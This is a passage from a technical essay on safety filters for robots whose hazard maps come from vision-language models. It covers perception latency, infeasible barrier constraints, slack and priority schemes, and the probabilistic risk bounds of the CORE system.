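An update that only adds ground to the safe set always meets the first part, because Ŝₖ then lies inside Ŝₖ₊₁. An update that removes ground, as happens when a hazard is detected, can fail it.

A robot that cannot stop at once may be inside the new safe set and still be unable to stay there. At 1.5 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by 1 m/s every second, a robot needs 1.125 m to stop. If an update puts the edge of a wet patch 1 m ahead, no available command will keep the robot out of the patch.

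A robot that meets the jump condition at every update can still be unsafe between updates. Each Ŝₖ has to lie inside the true safe set until the next update replaces it, but the true set can change before then. If someone spills coffee a second after the camera takes an image, Ŝ includes the area of the spill until software has processed a later image, and the robot may drive through the coffee.

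Control theory already has barrier conditions for systems with jumps. Bieker, Kussaba and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Construction of Barrier Functions for Switched Impulsive Systems*, bring several of them together in one theorem. A switch changes the equations of motion, as when a robot drives from tiles onto carpet. An impulse changes the state itself, as when a bouncing ball reverses its velocity. The theorem requires a single function h to satisfy a barrier condition under every version of the equations. For impulses it adds a requirement, here with the sign changed so that h is positive in the safe set:

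h(x⁺) ≥ θh(x⁻) for every safe state x⁻, with θ ≥ 0

Here x⁻ is the state just before the impulse and x⁺ is the state just after it. An impulse may reduce the margin, even to zero if θ = 0, but it may not move the state out of the safe set. Switches don't need this requirement because neither the state nor h jumps when the equations change.

In a perception update, h jumps while the state stays the same. The jump condition applies only to the robot's current state. The direct counterpart of the inequality, ĥₖ₊₁(x) ≥ θĥₖ(x) for every x in Ŝₖ, would prevent any update from removing states from the safe set, which would make it useless for a system whose purpose is to discover hazards.

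The weaker condition is harder to verify. Bieker and colleagues assume a known jump map, the function that gives the state after each impulse, so a designer can check the inequality for all safe states before the machine runs. A designer can't know in advance what safe set the vision-language model's next answer will produce, and so has to assume the jump condition or restrict the robot's motion so that it holds.

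### What CORE assumes

Ravichandran and colleagues assume the first part of the jump condition for CORE. Their Assumption 1 states that while the robot is in the safe set, an update cannot suddenly classify its current position as unsafe.

The second part follows from CORE's robot model, in which the command is a velocity and the robot can stop instantly. A zero command satisfies the barrier condition wherever ĥ ≥ 0, so CORE concludes that the quadratic program always has a solution. That conclusion depends on Assumption 1, because standing still violates the constraint once an update to Ŝ leaves the robot outside it.

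Ravichandran and colleagues explain that the assumption requires perception to identify unsafe regions before the robot enters them. Their detection-probability theorem supports this requirement by bounding the chance that the robot reaches an undetected region. The theorem does not cover ghost hazards, which could also cause the robot's position to be reclassified as unsafe.

CORE's implementation makes the assumption easier to meet because it discards measurements of anything closer than 3 m, where objects block the camera's view and lead the model to make mistakes. It also discards measurements beyond 7 m, where depth estimates become unreliable. An image therefore cannot change the map within 3 m of where the robot took it. If the robot moves less than 3 m before the update arrives, the update does not change the label of its current position, barring errors in tracking its movement.

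This ensures that Assumption 1 holds, but it does not necessarily keep the robot safe. If a cleaner puts down a wet-floor sign 2 m in front of the robot, CORE discards the measurements of the sign, so the wet floor stays in Ŝ and the robot drives into the water while still satisfying the jump condition.

### How far the robot travels before a constraint arrives

CORE's vision-language model takes 4.37 s on average to produce its rules. Grounding them takes another 0.75 s and enforcing them 0.04 s, for a total of 5.16 s from image to action. A robot driving at 1 m/s that photographs a hazard from 7 m away is 1.8 m from it when the constraint takes effect.

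The table repeats the calculation for 0.5 m/s and 0.35 m/s, the top speed in CORE's safety calculation. It assumes the robot drives straight at the hazard until the constraint arrives, then brakes at 1 m/s², the limit used for the car in the first section.

| Speed | Travelled in 5.16 s | Distance left when the constraint arrives | Distance left after braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 m/s | 1.8 m | 5.2 m | 5.1 m |
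| 0.5 m/s | 2.6 m | 4.4 m | 4.3 m |
| 1 m/s | 5.2 m | 1.8 m | 1.3 m |

At 1 m/s the robot travels more than 3 m before the update arrives, so the update can reclassify the ground under its wheels. The 3 m cut-off prevents this only if the robot stays below about 0.58 m/s.

The table uses average latencies, but actual latencies vary. The standard deviation of the grounding time is 1.14 s, more than its mean, because the number of rules differs from scene to scene. If each of the three stages took one standard deviation longer than average, the total would be 6.9 s. The robot moving at 1 m/s would then be 0.1 m from the hazard when the constraint arrived, but it needs 0.5 m to stop.

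The values in the table also apply only if the robot takes an image just as the hazard comes within 7 m. If the model processes one image at a time, the next image may come up to 4.37 s later. At 0.5 m/s, the robot would take that image from 4.8 m away and receive the constraint at 2.2 m. At 1 m/s, it would take the image from 2.6 m away, too close for CORE to use the measurement. At that speed it moves from 7 m to 3 m away in four seconds, so it can reach the hazard without taking a usable image of it.

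Two runs in CORE's own simulations failed because of a wrong rule. In both, the model missed the constraint at a critical moment and gave the right rules in later images, too late to prevent the violation.

The latency also affects CORE's probabilistic guarantee, which is calculated for a latency of about 3 s. That allows three observations while the robot covers 4 m at 0.35 m/s, but at 4.37 s per answer there is time for only two. The calculation uses a detection probability of about 75% per observation, so if the observations were independent, the chance of missing the hazard every time would rise from 1.6% to 6.3%. That is still below the permitted 10%, but it leaves much less margin if 75% is an overestimate.

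### Speed limits and unseen ground

The simplest remedy is to drive slowly enough to stop before any hazard that the system has not yet had time to report. With CORE's average latencies, the longest delay between a hazard coming within range and the constraint arriving is 4.37 + 5.16 = 9.53 s. With v as the speed in metres per second, the robot can stop in time if

9.53v + v²/2 ≤ 7

which gives a limit of about 0.71 m/s. A designer would have to replace the averages with upper bounds on the latency, and the limit would fall accordingly.

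The calculation also assumes that the model detects the hazard in the first usable image. If it misses the hazard once, CORE's floor grid needs two correct images to outweigh the miss, assuming every image adds the same number of points. The robot then needs three images while the hazard is between 7 m and 3 m away, which takes up to 13.1 s and limits its speed to 0.31 m/s, slightly below the top speed CORE assumes.

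A speed limit works only for stationary hazards. Someone walking towards the robot at 1 m/s covers 7 m in 7 s even if the robot stands still, and the constraint can take 9.53 s to arrive. Robots that work near people therefore need a faster sensor for moving obstacles, such as a laser scanner, whatever they use to interpret the scene.

Another remedy is to treat ground as unsafe until the model classifies it as safe. Ŝ then starts small, and most updates only add to it, so they meet the jump condition automatically. At a blind corner, the unseen floor lies outside Ŝ, so the filter slows the robot as it approaches.

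For this to work, ground must count as seen only after its depth has been measured and the vision-language model has checked it for hazards that depth does not reveal. Approved ground must also stay approved. If the model finds a wet patch that it overlooked in the previous image, or if something spills, the safe set loses approved ground that the robot may already be standing on.

The robot also needs to start on ground that counts as safe. In CORE's floor grid, the share of safe points is undefined for a cell with no points. If the software treated such cells as unsafe, a robot that discards all measurements within 3 m would start outside its own safe set. If it treated them as safe, the robot would be allowed to enter any hazard that was within 3 m at the start. CORE's probabilistic guarantee assumes that the area within 4 m of the starting point is safe, and someone has to make sure that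 it is.

### A stop that is always available

A robot can also keep a verified stop in reserve. Before the robot carries out a command, the software predicts where the command would take it and checks whether it could brake from there without leaving Ŝ. If so, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise, it brakes along the path the software checked one step earlier. As long as the robot starts with a safe stop available, it always has one.

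Backup barrier functions build this check into the filter. For example, the Segway filter of Cosner and colleagues simulates a backup controller one second ahead. Breeden and Panagou note that such methods can require the designer to know a backup controller or a safe end state in advance, and that they may be too conservative because they keep the robot near that state. Their own method instead predicts the nominal path, so it can correct a dangerous course early with a small change, but it does not guarantee that the correction stays within the motors' limits. For a robot whose safe set may shrink without warning, being able to stop within those limits is probably worth the extra caution.

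The software can check a stop only against the safe set it has at the time. A robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.5 m to stop. If an update reveals a wet patch 0.3 m ahead, the robot ends up 0.2 m inside the patch, although its stop was valid a moment earlier. The stop remains valid if no update can remove ground within the stopping distance from the safe set. CORE meets this requirement at 0.35 m/s, because the nearest ground that an average update can change is about 1.2 m ahead and the robot can stop in 0.06 m.

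Stopping must also leave the robot in a safe place. A delivery robot that stops in a hospital corridor is usually just a nuisance, but one that stops in front of a reversing forklift is in more danger than if it had kept moving.

### Margins that grow with verdict age

The remedies so far limit where the robot may go or how fast. A designer can also make the filter trust a verdict less as it gets older. Suppose the model judges whether something in the robot's path is a person or a harmless object, and let p be the filter's belief that it is a person. A new verdict moves p close to 0 or 1. Until the next one arrives, p drifts towards a cautious default p₀:

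p(a) = p₀ + (p(0) − p₀)e^(−λa)

where a is the verdict age and λ sets the speed of the drift. The filter multiplies p(a) by the extra distance it would keep from a person and adds the result to its ordinary clearance, along with a fixed buffer.

For example, let the extra distance for a person be 1 m, with p₀ = 0.8 and λ = 1 per second. A fresh "object" verdict that sets p to 0.04 adds only 4 cm. If no new verdict arrives, the added distance grows to 0.52 m after one second and 0.76 m after three. After a "person" verdict, the added distance starts near 1 m and shrinks towards 0.8 m.

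In August 2026, a robotics team reported tests of this rule on a Niryo NED3 Pro, a small, low-cost robot arm. The arm carried an object across a table while a vision-language model counted the human hands in the camera image. The team compared the rule with trusting the latest verdict until the next one arrived, and with treating everything as a person.

In a simplified simulation where a harmless obstacle stayed in the way, treating everything as a person prevented every delivery, while the age rule allowed all of them. In a harder scenario, a person replaced the object between two verdicts. With no fixed buffer for any rule, the age rule was significantly better than trusting the latest verdict at avoiding movement close to the person. When the team gave both rules the same buffer, the difference disappeared. The wider margin kept the arm near the hazard for longer, so the arm was more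 often there when the person appeared.

The hardware runs used a box as the obstacle, with a hand sometimes in view.

| Rule | Outcome on the arm |
|---|---|
| Margin grows with verdict age | Two deliveries and one protective stop in three runs, always clear of the detected obstacle |
| Trust the latest verdict | Six deliveries in six runs, but in one the tool ended up inside the detected outline |
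| Treat everything as a person | No movement while the obstacle was present |

In one run with the age rule, the radius around the obstacle was 158 mm after a "person" verdict, and the arm stood still. A new "object" verdict reduced the radius to 56 mm, and the arm moved around the box. In the run that went wrong, the arm acted on the latest verdict and used a radius of only 30 mm.

The direct cause of that failure was a gap in detection, not an old verdict. The detector lost the obstacle for four control steps, and the arm resumed its path. When the detector found the obstacle again, the tool was already inside the obstacle's outline. Similar gaps occurred in the runs with the age rule, but that rule also had a 12 mm buffer that the others lacked. The hardware runs therefore show that the margin changes as intended, but not that the age rule is safer. With only three runs, all without an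 incursion, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

The team also proved that the rule guarantees separation if the buffer covers whatever part of a person's extra distance the filter has left out. The buffer must be largest just after a confident "object" verdict, when the filter has left out almost all of that distance. On the Niryo arm, the full extra distance was 48 mm, so the buffer would have had to be about 46 mm instead of 12 mm. But with a 46 mm buffer, the filter would keep almost the same distance from a box as from a person, so distinguishing between them would have little benefit.

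### A fallback for stale answers

*Dynamic Control Barrier Function Regulation with Vision-Language Models* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) describes AlphaAdj, a navigation filter that stops using a vision-language model's answer when it is too old. Every half second, the robot sends the model a camera image, and the model rates the risk of collision from 0 to 1. The reply takes 0.695 s on average, while the filter keeps running 60 times a second.

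A higher risk rating lowers α, so the filter intervenes earlier. The software also calculates an upper limit on α from the robot's speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle, and the filter uses whichever value is lower. If no new reply arrives within a set time, the filter ignores the model and uses a stricter version of this upper limit.

Chen and Chandra tested AlphaAdj in simulation on four obstacle courses, each in two environments.

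| Version | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaAdj | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| No geometric limit | 6 of 8 | 2 |
| Highest α throughout | 2 of 8 | 6 |
| Lowest α throughout | 7 of 8 | 0 |

The robot's paths were 18.5% longer on average with the lowest α than with AlphaAdj. The geometric limit clearly helped, but removing it also removed the fallback, so the comparison does not show how much the staleness test contributed.

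In theory, even an outdated α should not cause a collision, because α does not change the safe set. The collisions at the highest α suggest that some other premise of the theorem failed. The robot may have been unable to follow the filter's commands, since the filter can calculate a velocity in any direction, but a robot with two driven wheels has to turn before it can move sideways.

AlphaAdj can therefore reasonably ignore a stale answer, since the obstacles remain in Ŝ. In CORE, the model's answers determine the forbidden regions, so discarding an old answer could put a wet patch back into the safe set. A conservative fallback for such a system would keep every known hazard off limits, approve no new ground and stop the robot if the next answer took too long.

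The clock for any of these rules should start when the camera takes the image. AlphaAdj starts it when the reply arrives, by which time the image is already about 0.7 s old. If the next reply comes half a second later, the filter has been relying on an image up to 1.2 s old, and a robot moving at its top speed of 0.5 m/s has travelled 0.6 m in that time. The filter on the Niryo arm also started the clock too late, when the model finished its answer. It also counted an unreadable reply as zero hands, so a malfunctioning model had the same effect on the margin as a fresh report of no hands.

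## When the perceived constraints cannot all be met

If no available command satisfies all of a safety filter's constraints at once, the constraints are infeasible, so the quadratic program has no solution and the theorem no longer applies. Engineers can prevent such conflicts among constraints they write themselves, but a vision-language model produces its constraints scene by scene, and nobody has checked whether these conflict or whether the robot can brake hard enough to obey them.

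### Two conflicts

Suppose a robot is driving down a corridor, and x is the position of its centre across the corridor, measured from the left. The software estimates where each wall is and adds half the robot's width and a margin for error. By this estimate the robot must stay to the right of a = 1.0 m and to the left of b = 0.8 m, and it is at 0.9 m. The barrier functions are h₁ = x − a and h₂ = b − x, both −0.1 m. If u is the sideways velocity, positive to the right, and α(h) = h per second, the two conditions are

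u ≥ 0.1 m/s and u ≤ −0.1 m/s

No velocity satisfies both constraints, and no position across the corridor would either. The corridor may still be passable. If the correct limits are 0.85 m and 0.95 m, the robot is exactly where it should be, and two perception errors of 15 cm each have made the corridor appear impassable.

A single hazard can also leave the robot without a valid command. A robot driving at 2 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop, but a late update first reports a wet patch 1 m ahead. A barrier function that allows for braking is h = d − v²/2, where d is the distance to the patch and v is the speed, which gives 1 − 2 = −1 m. The barrier condition then requires braking at 1.5 m/s² or more, which the robot cannot do. Full braking brings it to rest 1 m inside the patch. *Learning Feasibility Constraints for Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Cassandras and Belta, 2023)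 describes the same problem for a robot that approaches an obstacle too fast.

Chen, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments*, classify such conflicts by their cause. The braking case is inherent infeasibility, because no command avoids the hazard. The corridor resembles their example of method infeasibility, in which the constraints rule out a movement that is safe. A humanoid's wrist is between two parallel surfaces that are too close together, and each constraint pushes it towards the opposite surface, although the robot could slide its arm out through the opening. Joints can also cause a conflict, since a bent arm may be unable to pull its hand back as fast as an extended one.

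### Checking compatibility in advance

At a given state, each barrier condition has the form cᵢ + dᵢ·u ≥ 0, where cᵢ and dᵢ don't depend on the command. The conditions are compatible if one command satisfies them all. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, use an exact test for this. The conditions are compatible if and only if, for all weights λᵢ ≥ 0,

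Σλᵢdᵢ = 0 implies Σλᵢcᵢ ≥ 0

The test is to find a weighted sum of the conditions in which the command cancels out. If the remainder is negative, no command can meet all the conditions. In the corridor, d₁ = 1 and d₂ = −1, so equal weights cancel the command and leave b − a, which is −0.2. If b were greater than a, the two conditions would be compatible at every x.

Cohen and colleagues extend this to systems with several outputs, such as a drone's height and sideways position, each with an upper and a lower limit. The barrier conditions are compatible if every upper limit exceeds its lower limit and the commands can steer the outputs independently. The result assumes that commands can be arbitrarily large, so it covers the corridor but not the braking robot.

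Breeden and Panagou (2022), in *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, include limits on the command. They look for a viability domain, a set in which every state has some permitted sequence of commands that keeps the robot inside. One of their examples shows why checking each barrier separately is not enough. With the walls at a right angle, the example amounts to a robot driving at 1 m/s straight at a corner 0.25 m away, with acceleration limits of 1 m/s² along its path and 1 m/s² sideways. If there were only one wall, the robot could just avoid it by braking and swerving together. But swerving away from either wall takes the robot towards the other, so with both walls it can only brake, and it needs 0.5 m to stop.

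Their remedy is to design each barrier as if the robot had less acceleration than it has. If each barrier in the example relies on only half the acceleration in each direction, the required sideways accelerations cancel and the required braking adds up to full braking. The robot then starts to brake at least 0.5 m from the corner. The method requires the barriers to be non-interfering, meaning that the push required by one barrier never works against another. If the barriers do interfere, an algorithm removes states from the set until the rest form a viability domain.

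These checks need the barrier functions beforehand and can be slow. Chen and colleagues note that the method of Breeden and Panagou took more than 1,000 seconds on a four-dimensional problem with two constraints. An engineer can wait that long and then redesign a barrier that fails the check, but a robot that has just received a new rule may already be in a state where that rule conflicts with another. Software can still run the test of Cohen and colleagues at the robot's current state, which shows whether a valid command exists now but not whether one will exist a second later.

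Xiao and colleagues assume that the designer knows the shapes of the obstacles but not their locations. For each shape, they sample nearby states in advance, check whether the quadratic program has a solution in each one, and train a classifier to separate the states with a solution from those without. The classifier's boundary becomes an extra constraint that keeps the robot out of states with no solution. They suggest covering unknown shapes with known ones, such as circles, and a designer could do the same with the regions that a vision-language model requests. The method still assumes that the program has a solution when the robot starts, so it would not help the robot that first learns of the wet patch from 1 m away.

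Another option is to supply a state that meets all the constraints. *CSF* (2026) describes a filter for software that generates a humanoid's movements. The filter uses a safe reference at which the function for every active constraint is zero, and assumes these functions are affine, meaning they change at a constant rate in any given direction. Moving a proposed pose 30% of the way to the reference then removes 30% of every violation, so the program always has a solution. A separate controller has to make the robot follow the altered movement, and the argument does not prove that it can. The corridor has no such reference, because x cannot be both 1.0 m and 0.8 m.

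### Slack variables

A common way to guarantee a solution is to add a slack variable, s, which allows the filter to violate a constraint at a price:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² + ps² over u and s, subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h) − s and s ≥ 0

Here u₀ is the nominal command and p sets the penalty on s. A large enough s satisfies any barrier condition, but the resulting command may not be safe, as *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Zinage and Bakolas, 2025) points out.

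The filter may use slack on a softened constraint even when nothing conflicts with it. In the running example, a robot with a nominal command of 2 m/s drives straight at an obstacle and should stop 0.5 m from it. The filter could easily enforce this, but with p = 10 the robot stops 0.3 m from the obstacle, because a small violation adds less to the objective than a further departure from the nominal command would. With p = 100 it still stops 2 cm inside the margin.

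A bound on the slack would give a weaker guarantee. If s never exceeded 0.2 m/s in this example, the robot would never be more than 0.2 m inside the margin. But finding such a bound requires knowing the worst possible conflict in advance.

The penalty on rotation that Brunke and colleagues use to keep a cup upright is a preference of this kind. It makes sense for small angles, since a cup can tilt a little without spilling and a ban on all rotation would block many harmless movements. But the penalty sets no maximum angle, so the theorem does not guarantee that the water stays in the cup. A strict limit, such as 20°, would also allow small rotations and could have its own barrier function, but it might conflict with the regions the cup has to avoid.

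### The projected safe set method

Chen and colleagues separate the two aims that ordinary slack combines. Their projected safe set algorithm first finds the smallest total violation that makes the constraints feasible, without using the nominal command. It then fixes the slack at those values and finds the permitted command nearest to the nominal one. For the robot driving at the obstacle, the smallest violation is zero, so the robot stops at the margin as it should.

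They tested the method on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that had to reach targets among up to 50 still or moving spheres. The robot's body was covered by 19 collision volumes, so the filter had to consider up to 950 body-obstacle pairs, plus 29 pairs of body parts that could hit each other. They compared three filters on eight tasks. One applied the nominal command whenever its optimization problem had no solution, which led to large violations and collisions. Ordinary slack reduced the violations, and the projected method reduced them further.

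Ordinary slack sometimes did better on the task by allowing more constraint violation. Among penalty weights from 1 to 900,000, the best choice varied from task to task, whereas the projected method reached a good compromise in all eight tasks without tuning. In a hardware test, an operator used a G1 robot to reach into a cabinet with both arms and deliberately made risky movements. The filter prevented collisions, although it had to relax some constraints to do so.

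Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot bound the violation once the method relaxes a constraint, so no safety guarantee holds from then on. In his thesis, *Rethinking Robot Safety* (2026), Chen presents the method as a response to "the inevitable case of imperfect safety value functions".

The tests gave every constraint the same weight, which is harder to justify for perceived hazards. In the corridor, equal weights give a sideways velocity of zero, so the robot stays 0.1 m on the wrong side of both limits. If the perception model reports the left wall twice, minimizing the violation now moves the robot right at 3 cm/s, although the corridor hasn't changed. Neither constraint affects forward motion, so the robot keeps driving forward. Continuing is sensible if the walls are misplaced on the map, but not if the limits come from a real spill on one side and a person on the other.

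### Priorities and dropped constraints

A designer can instead rank the constraints in advance, so that the filter satisfies the most important one first and then comes as close as it can to satisfying the next. A more drastic option is to drop a constraint, so that the filter ignores it completely. The table compares these responses in the corridor for a nominal command that would move the robot to the right at 0.3 m/s.

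| Response | Sideways velocity at 0.9 m | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total violation | 0 | None for either limit |
| Left limit has priority | 0.1 m/s to the right | The robot returns to the correct side of the left limit |
| Right limit dropped | 0.3 m/s to the right | The same for the left limit, and nothing restrains the robot on the right |
| Stop | 0 | None for either limit |

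With the priority order, the robot approaches 1.0 m. If the right-hand limit is really 0.95 m, the robot ends up 5 cm beyond it, but it would have been safe at 0.9 m. Sharing the violation works better when both limits are slightly wrong, but if one limit marks a staircase and the other a wet patch, giving the staircase priority is safer.

Rousseas, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers*, develop a method for choosing which constraints to drop. They object that slack can spread small violations over many constraints when the filter could have enforced most of them exactly. But finding the largest set of constraints that can hold together is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. A computer can check all 1,024 subsets of ten constraints, but 200 constraints have more than 10⁶⁰ subsets. Rousseas and colleagues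 therefore decide which constraints to drop by calculating how much each one contributes to the conflict. In simulation, their method performed about as well as existing ones and needed less computation.

The method divides constraints into hard ones, which the filter always enforces, and soft ones, which it may drop. It assumes that the hard constraints can all be met together in every state. A designer can plausibly establish this for motor limits and a few fixed rules, but not for every constraint a vision-language model may output. The model's constraints would then have to be soft, so the guarantee would not cover the spills and fires that the model was added to prevent.

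Keeping as many constraints as possible also works poorly when some of them are wrong. Language models can propose many unnecessary constraints, as Brunke and colleagues' model did, and the largest compatible set might keep those and drop the one that protects a person. Ranking constraints by the harm they prevent would be better, but if the vision-language model mistakes a person for a coat stand, the constraint that protects that person will be ranked wrongly.

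A conflict between constraints can also reveal a perception error. If a robot has been driving down a corridor without trouble and its map suddenly shows no permitted position, at least one of the perceived constraints is probably wrong. Slack hides the error because the optimization still has a solution, so the software should record how much slack it uses and report a fault if the slack persists.

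### When a zero command is valid

Stopping may seem to avoid all these choices, and Ravichandran and colleagues rely on it for CORE. They give control-affine dynamics as part of the reason why the program always has a solution, but such dynamics are not enough. Under a zero command the state changes at the rate f(x), so the barrier condition becomes

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −α(h(x))

CORE's commands are velocities, so f is zero and a zero command satisfies the condition wherever h ≥ 0. But a robot commanded by acceleration keeps its current speed under a zero command, and a drone with no thrust falls. Ravichandran and colleagues list high-speed driving among the cases that would need a more detailed model and a more complex controller.

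If an update puts CORE's robot outside Ŝ, a zero command no longer satisfies the condition, but another command may. CORE uses α(h) = 0.25h per second, and its h is a distance, so a robot 0.2 m outside the set satisfies the condition if it moves towards the nearest edge at 0.05 m/s. This assumes that the map still contains safe ground the robot can reach. Because h is a straight-line distance, the nearest safe ground could be on the other side of a thin partition.

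CORE also avoids the conflict in the corridor, because it combines all its rules into one map and one barrier function. If the two forbidden regions overlap, the whole width of the corridor is unsafe and the robot is outside Ŝ. The single condition then directs the robot along the corridor towards the nearest safe ground. Separate conditions miss this kind of way out in the humanoid wrist example.

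Stopping can also make a perception error last, such as the ghost obstacles that blocked CORE's robot in simulation. CORE can correct its map by collecting more measurements, but it discards any taken from less than 3 m away. A robot that has stopped just short of a ghost obstacle therefore cannot correct the error while it waits, and would have to back away about 3 m before new images could remove the obstacle from the map.

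### When stopping is unsafe

If a walking humanoid freezes in the middle of a step, its joints may stop within a fraction of a second, but its body keeps moving and it falls, perhaps onto the person it stopped for. To stop safely, it may have to take another step, and the filter must not block that step. The experiments of Chen and colleagues do not address this problem because their model does not simulate balance. It either fixes the robot's pelvis in place or lets its base move freely.

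A robot arm holding a hot pan can usually keep still, but the danger may grow while it does. The pan might be above a plastic tray that softens in the heat, or within reach of a child. A barrier function of the arm's position keeps the same value while the arm is still, so the filter would not respond to the growing danger. If the arm stopped because the perception model falsely detected a hazard above the only clear part of the worktop, it cannot put the pan down there either.

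A robot standing in a doorway may be stable and harmless, but if a fire alarm sounds, it is blocking an exit. A rule to keep exits clear would then make its position unsafe and require it to move, while another rule might forbid it to approach the people coming towards it. If the doorway is narrow, there may be no command that satisfies both rules.

In all three cases the robot needs a plan for reaching a state where it can safely remain, such as standing on both feet, putting the pan on a heatproof surface or waiting beside the door. The plan must work within the robot's physical limits and take priority over any other constraints it conflicts with. The plan also depends on perception, and the map that produced the conflict may be wrong about the worktop too. A kitchen robot could reduce that risk by finding a clear, heatproof place for the pan before picking it up, and refusing the task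 if it cannot find one.

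## Dividing the residual risk between perception and control

A robot that relies on a perceived safe set can fail because the model chose the wrong rule, the software misplaced a region, an update came late, or the motors could not carry out the filter's command. Residual risk is the probability and severity of harm that remain after the designers have addressed these failures. The designers need a total for the whole robot to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and they need a limit on each component's share of that total to design the components.

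### Adding up the failures

Let F be the event that some perception premise fails during a run, so that Ŝ permits a state outside S or changes too late. Let L be the event that the robot leaves S. A run in which L occurs either includes a perception failure or does not, so

P(L) = P(L and F) + P(L and not F) ≤ P(F) + P(L | not F)

P(F) is the risk from perception, and P(L | not F) is the risk from control, because a robot whose perception premises hold can leave S only by leaving Ŝ. A developer can break P(F) down further with the union bound. The probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the failures are dependent.

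Suppose that in one run the rule is wrong with probability 3%, the location is wrong with probability 2%, an update is late with probability 1%, and control fails with probability 0.1%. The total risk is then at most their sum, 6.1%. The chance of at least one failure is 5.98% if the failures are independent, and 3% if they overlap as much as possible. Adding the probabilities therefore overstates the risk only a little when they are low, and never understates it.

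Multiplying failure rates can understate the risk. If two detectors each miss 1% of wet-floor signs and the robot enters the water only when both miss the sign, multiplying gives a risk of 0.01%, which is correct only if the detectors fail independently. If both miss the same signs, the risk is 1%, a hundred times as high.

The split somewhat overstates the risk because it counts every perception failure as harmful, even a missed puddle in a room the robot never enters. It still shows that almost all of the observed risk was in P(F), since CORE's failures and the 12 that Miao and colleagues could not correct all came from perception.

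### CORE's theorem

Ravichandran and colleagues use the same kind of addition in Theorem 1, which limits CORE's risk of ever entering an undetected unsafe region to δ. Of this, γ is reserved for contexts in which the detection probability m is invalid, and the remaining δ − γ covers chance failures in all other contexts.

Let r be the distance to the nearest unsafe region that the robot has not detected. The proof works with a quantity that rises as this region gets closer:

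D = c/(r + ℓ)

The designer chooses the positive constants c and ℓ. When the robot enters the region, r is zero and D reaches c/ℓ. After k observations from one place, the expected value of D satisfies

E[D] ≤ ∫ c(1 − m(r))ᵏ / ((r + ℓ)Z) dr

where Z makes the weights add up to one. The factor (1 − m(r))ᵏ is the chance that a region at distance r has escaped all k observations. It shrinks fastest where detection is most reliable, which is close to the robot, so further observations push the likely position of any undetected region outwards and lower the expected value. The theorem requires the robot to make enough observations to keep E[D] at or below c(δ − γ)/ℓ.

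For its certificate, CORE uses c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1, with distances in metres. D is then 0.24 when an undetected unsafe region is 4 m away and 10 when the robot enters it. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0, E[D] may not exceed 1. Because D is never negative, this limit means that the robot is in an undetected unsafe region with a probability of at most 10% at any given moment.

### From any given moment to the whole run

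The theorem claims more than this, namely that the robot has at most a 10% chance of entering such a region at any time during the run. That step relies on Ville's inequality, which *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) states as

P(Xₙ ever reaches b) ≤ E[X₀]/b

for any b above zero, provided that X is a nonnegative supermartingale. In a supermartingale, the expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than the present value. A gambler's money in a casino behaves like this if the gambler can't borrow. Someone who starts with €1 and plays games that are fair or worse has at most a 10% chance of ever holding €10, however long the evening.

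D can have a small mean at every step and still be likely to reach a high value eventually. Suppose D is drawn independently at each step and equals 10 with probability 10% and practically zero otherwise. Its mean is 1 at every step, so it meets the theorem's stated condition. But the probability that it has reached 10 at least once is 65% after ten steps and 90% after 22. The process is not a supermartingale, because when its current value is near zero, its expected next value is 1.

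The statement of Theorem 1 contains only the condition on the mean. The appendix adds the supermartingale property, with the claim that the controllers in its optimisation satisfy it. According to a footnote, a less cautious controller might let the expected value of D grow from a low level, but the process would then be an E-process, a more general kind that also obeys Ville's inequality. However, the mean of an E-process must stay bounded even at times chosen by watching the process, such as when the robot first enters a hazard. The independent draws don't meet this requirement, because D always equals 10 when it first reaches 10.

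I doubt that ordinary driving passes the test without further assumptions. A robot that has left one hazard behind and turns into an unfamiliar corridor may be approaching another, so I expect D to rise from a low value repeatedly. The appendix states the required property but doesn't prove it for a sequence of new hazards, and the calculation behind the certificate covers only one straight approach from 4 m away. With a 1.6% chance of missing each hazard in three independent looks, the union bound shows that a 10% risk budget covers at most six hazards per run.

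In related work, the safety bound depends explicitly on the number of steps. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023), whose technique CORE follows, scales and shifts h over time to construct a supermartingale before applying Ville's inequality over a fixed number of steps. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) notes that such bounds rise towards 1 as the number of steps grows. For example, if h starts at its maximum and its expected value at each step is at least 99.9% of its previous value, the bound on the probability of leaving the safe set is 9.5% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. These results concern random disturbances to the motion, but a bound on missed hazards ought to depend on the length of the run in a similar way.

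### The certificate and the evidence for it

To allow for sampling error, Ravichandran and colleagues based the certificate on a detection probability of 75%, below the 85% they measured on unsafe predicates. If the 100 test images were independent, 75% would be roughly the lower limit at 99% confidence.

The paper's main text assigns γ a third of the total risk, which would leave 6.7% for bad luck, but the appendix's calculation uses γ = 0. The appendix describes the assumption behind this, that 75% holds in every context, as "not conservative". The difference matters when there is time for only two looks, which is all that CORE's measured latency allows. The appendix's formula gives E[D] of about 0.71 with two looks and 0.26 with three, both below the limit of 1. If γ were a third of δ, the limit would be 0.67, and two looks would no longer be enough unless the designer also made ℓ smaller.

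Ravichandran and colleagues consider the bound validated by their simulation, which had two failures in 30 hazardous runs. However, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends from 0.8% to 22.1%. A result at least this good would occur 41% of the time if the true failure rate were 10%, and 4% of the time if it were 20%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 10% would require 29 runs without a failure or 61 runs with two failures. These figures also assume independent runs, but CORE's runs repeated the same six tasks. The result is compatible with the certificate, but it would be almost as compatible with a certificate half as strong.

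### Misses that repeat

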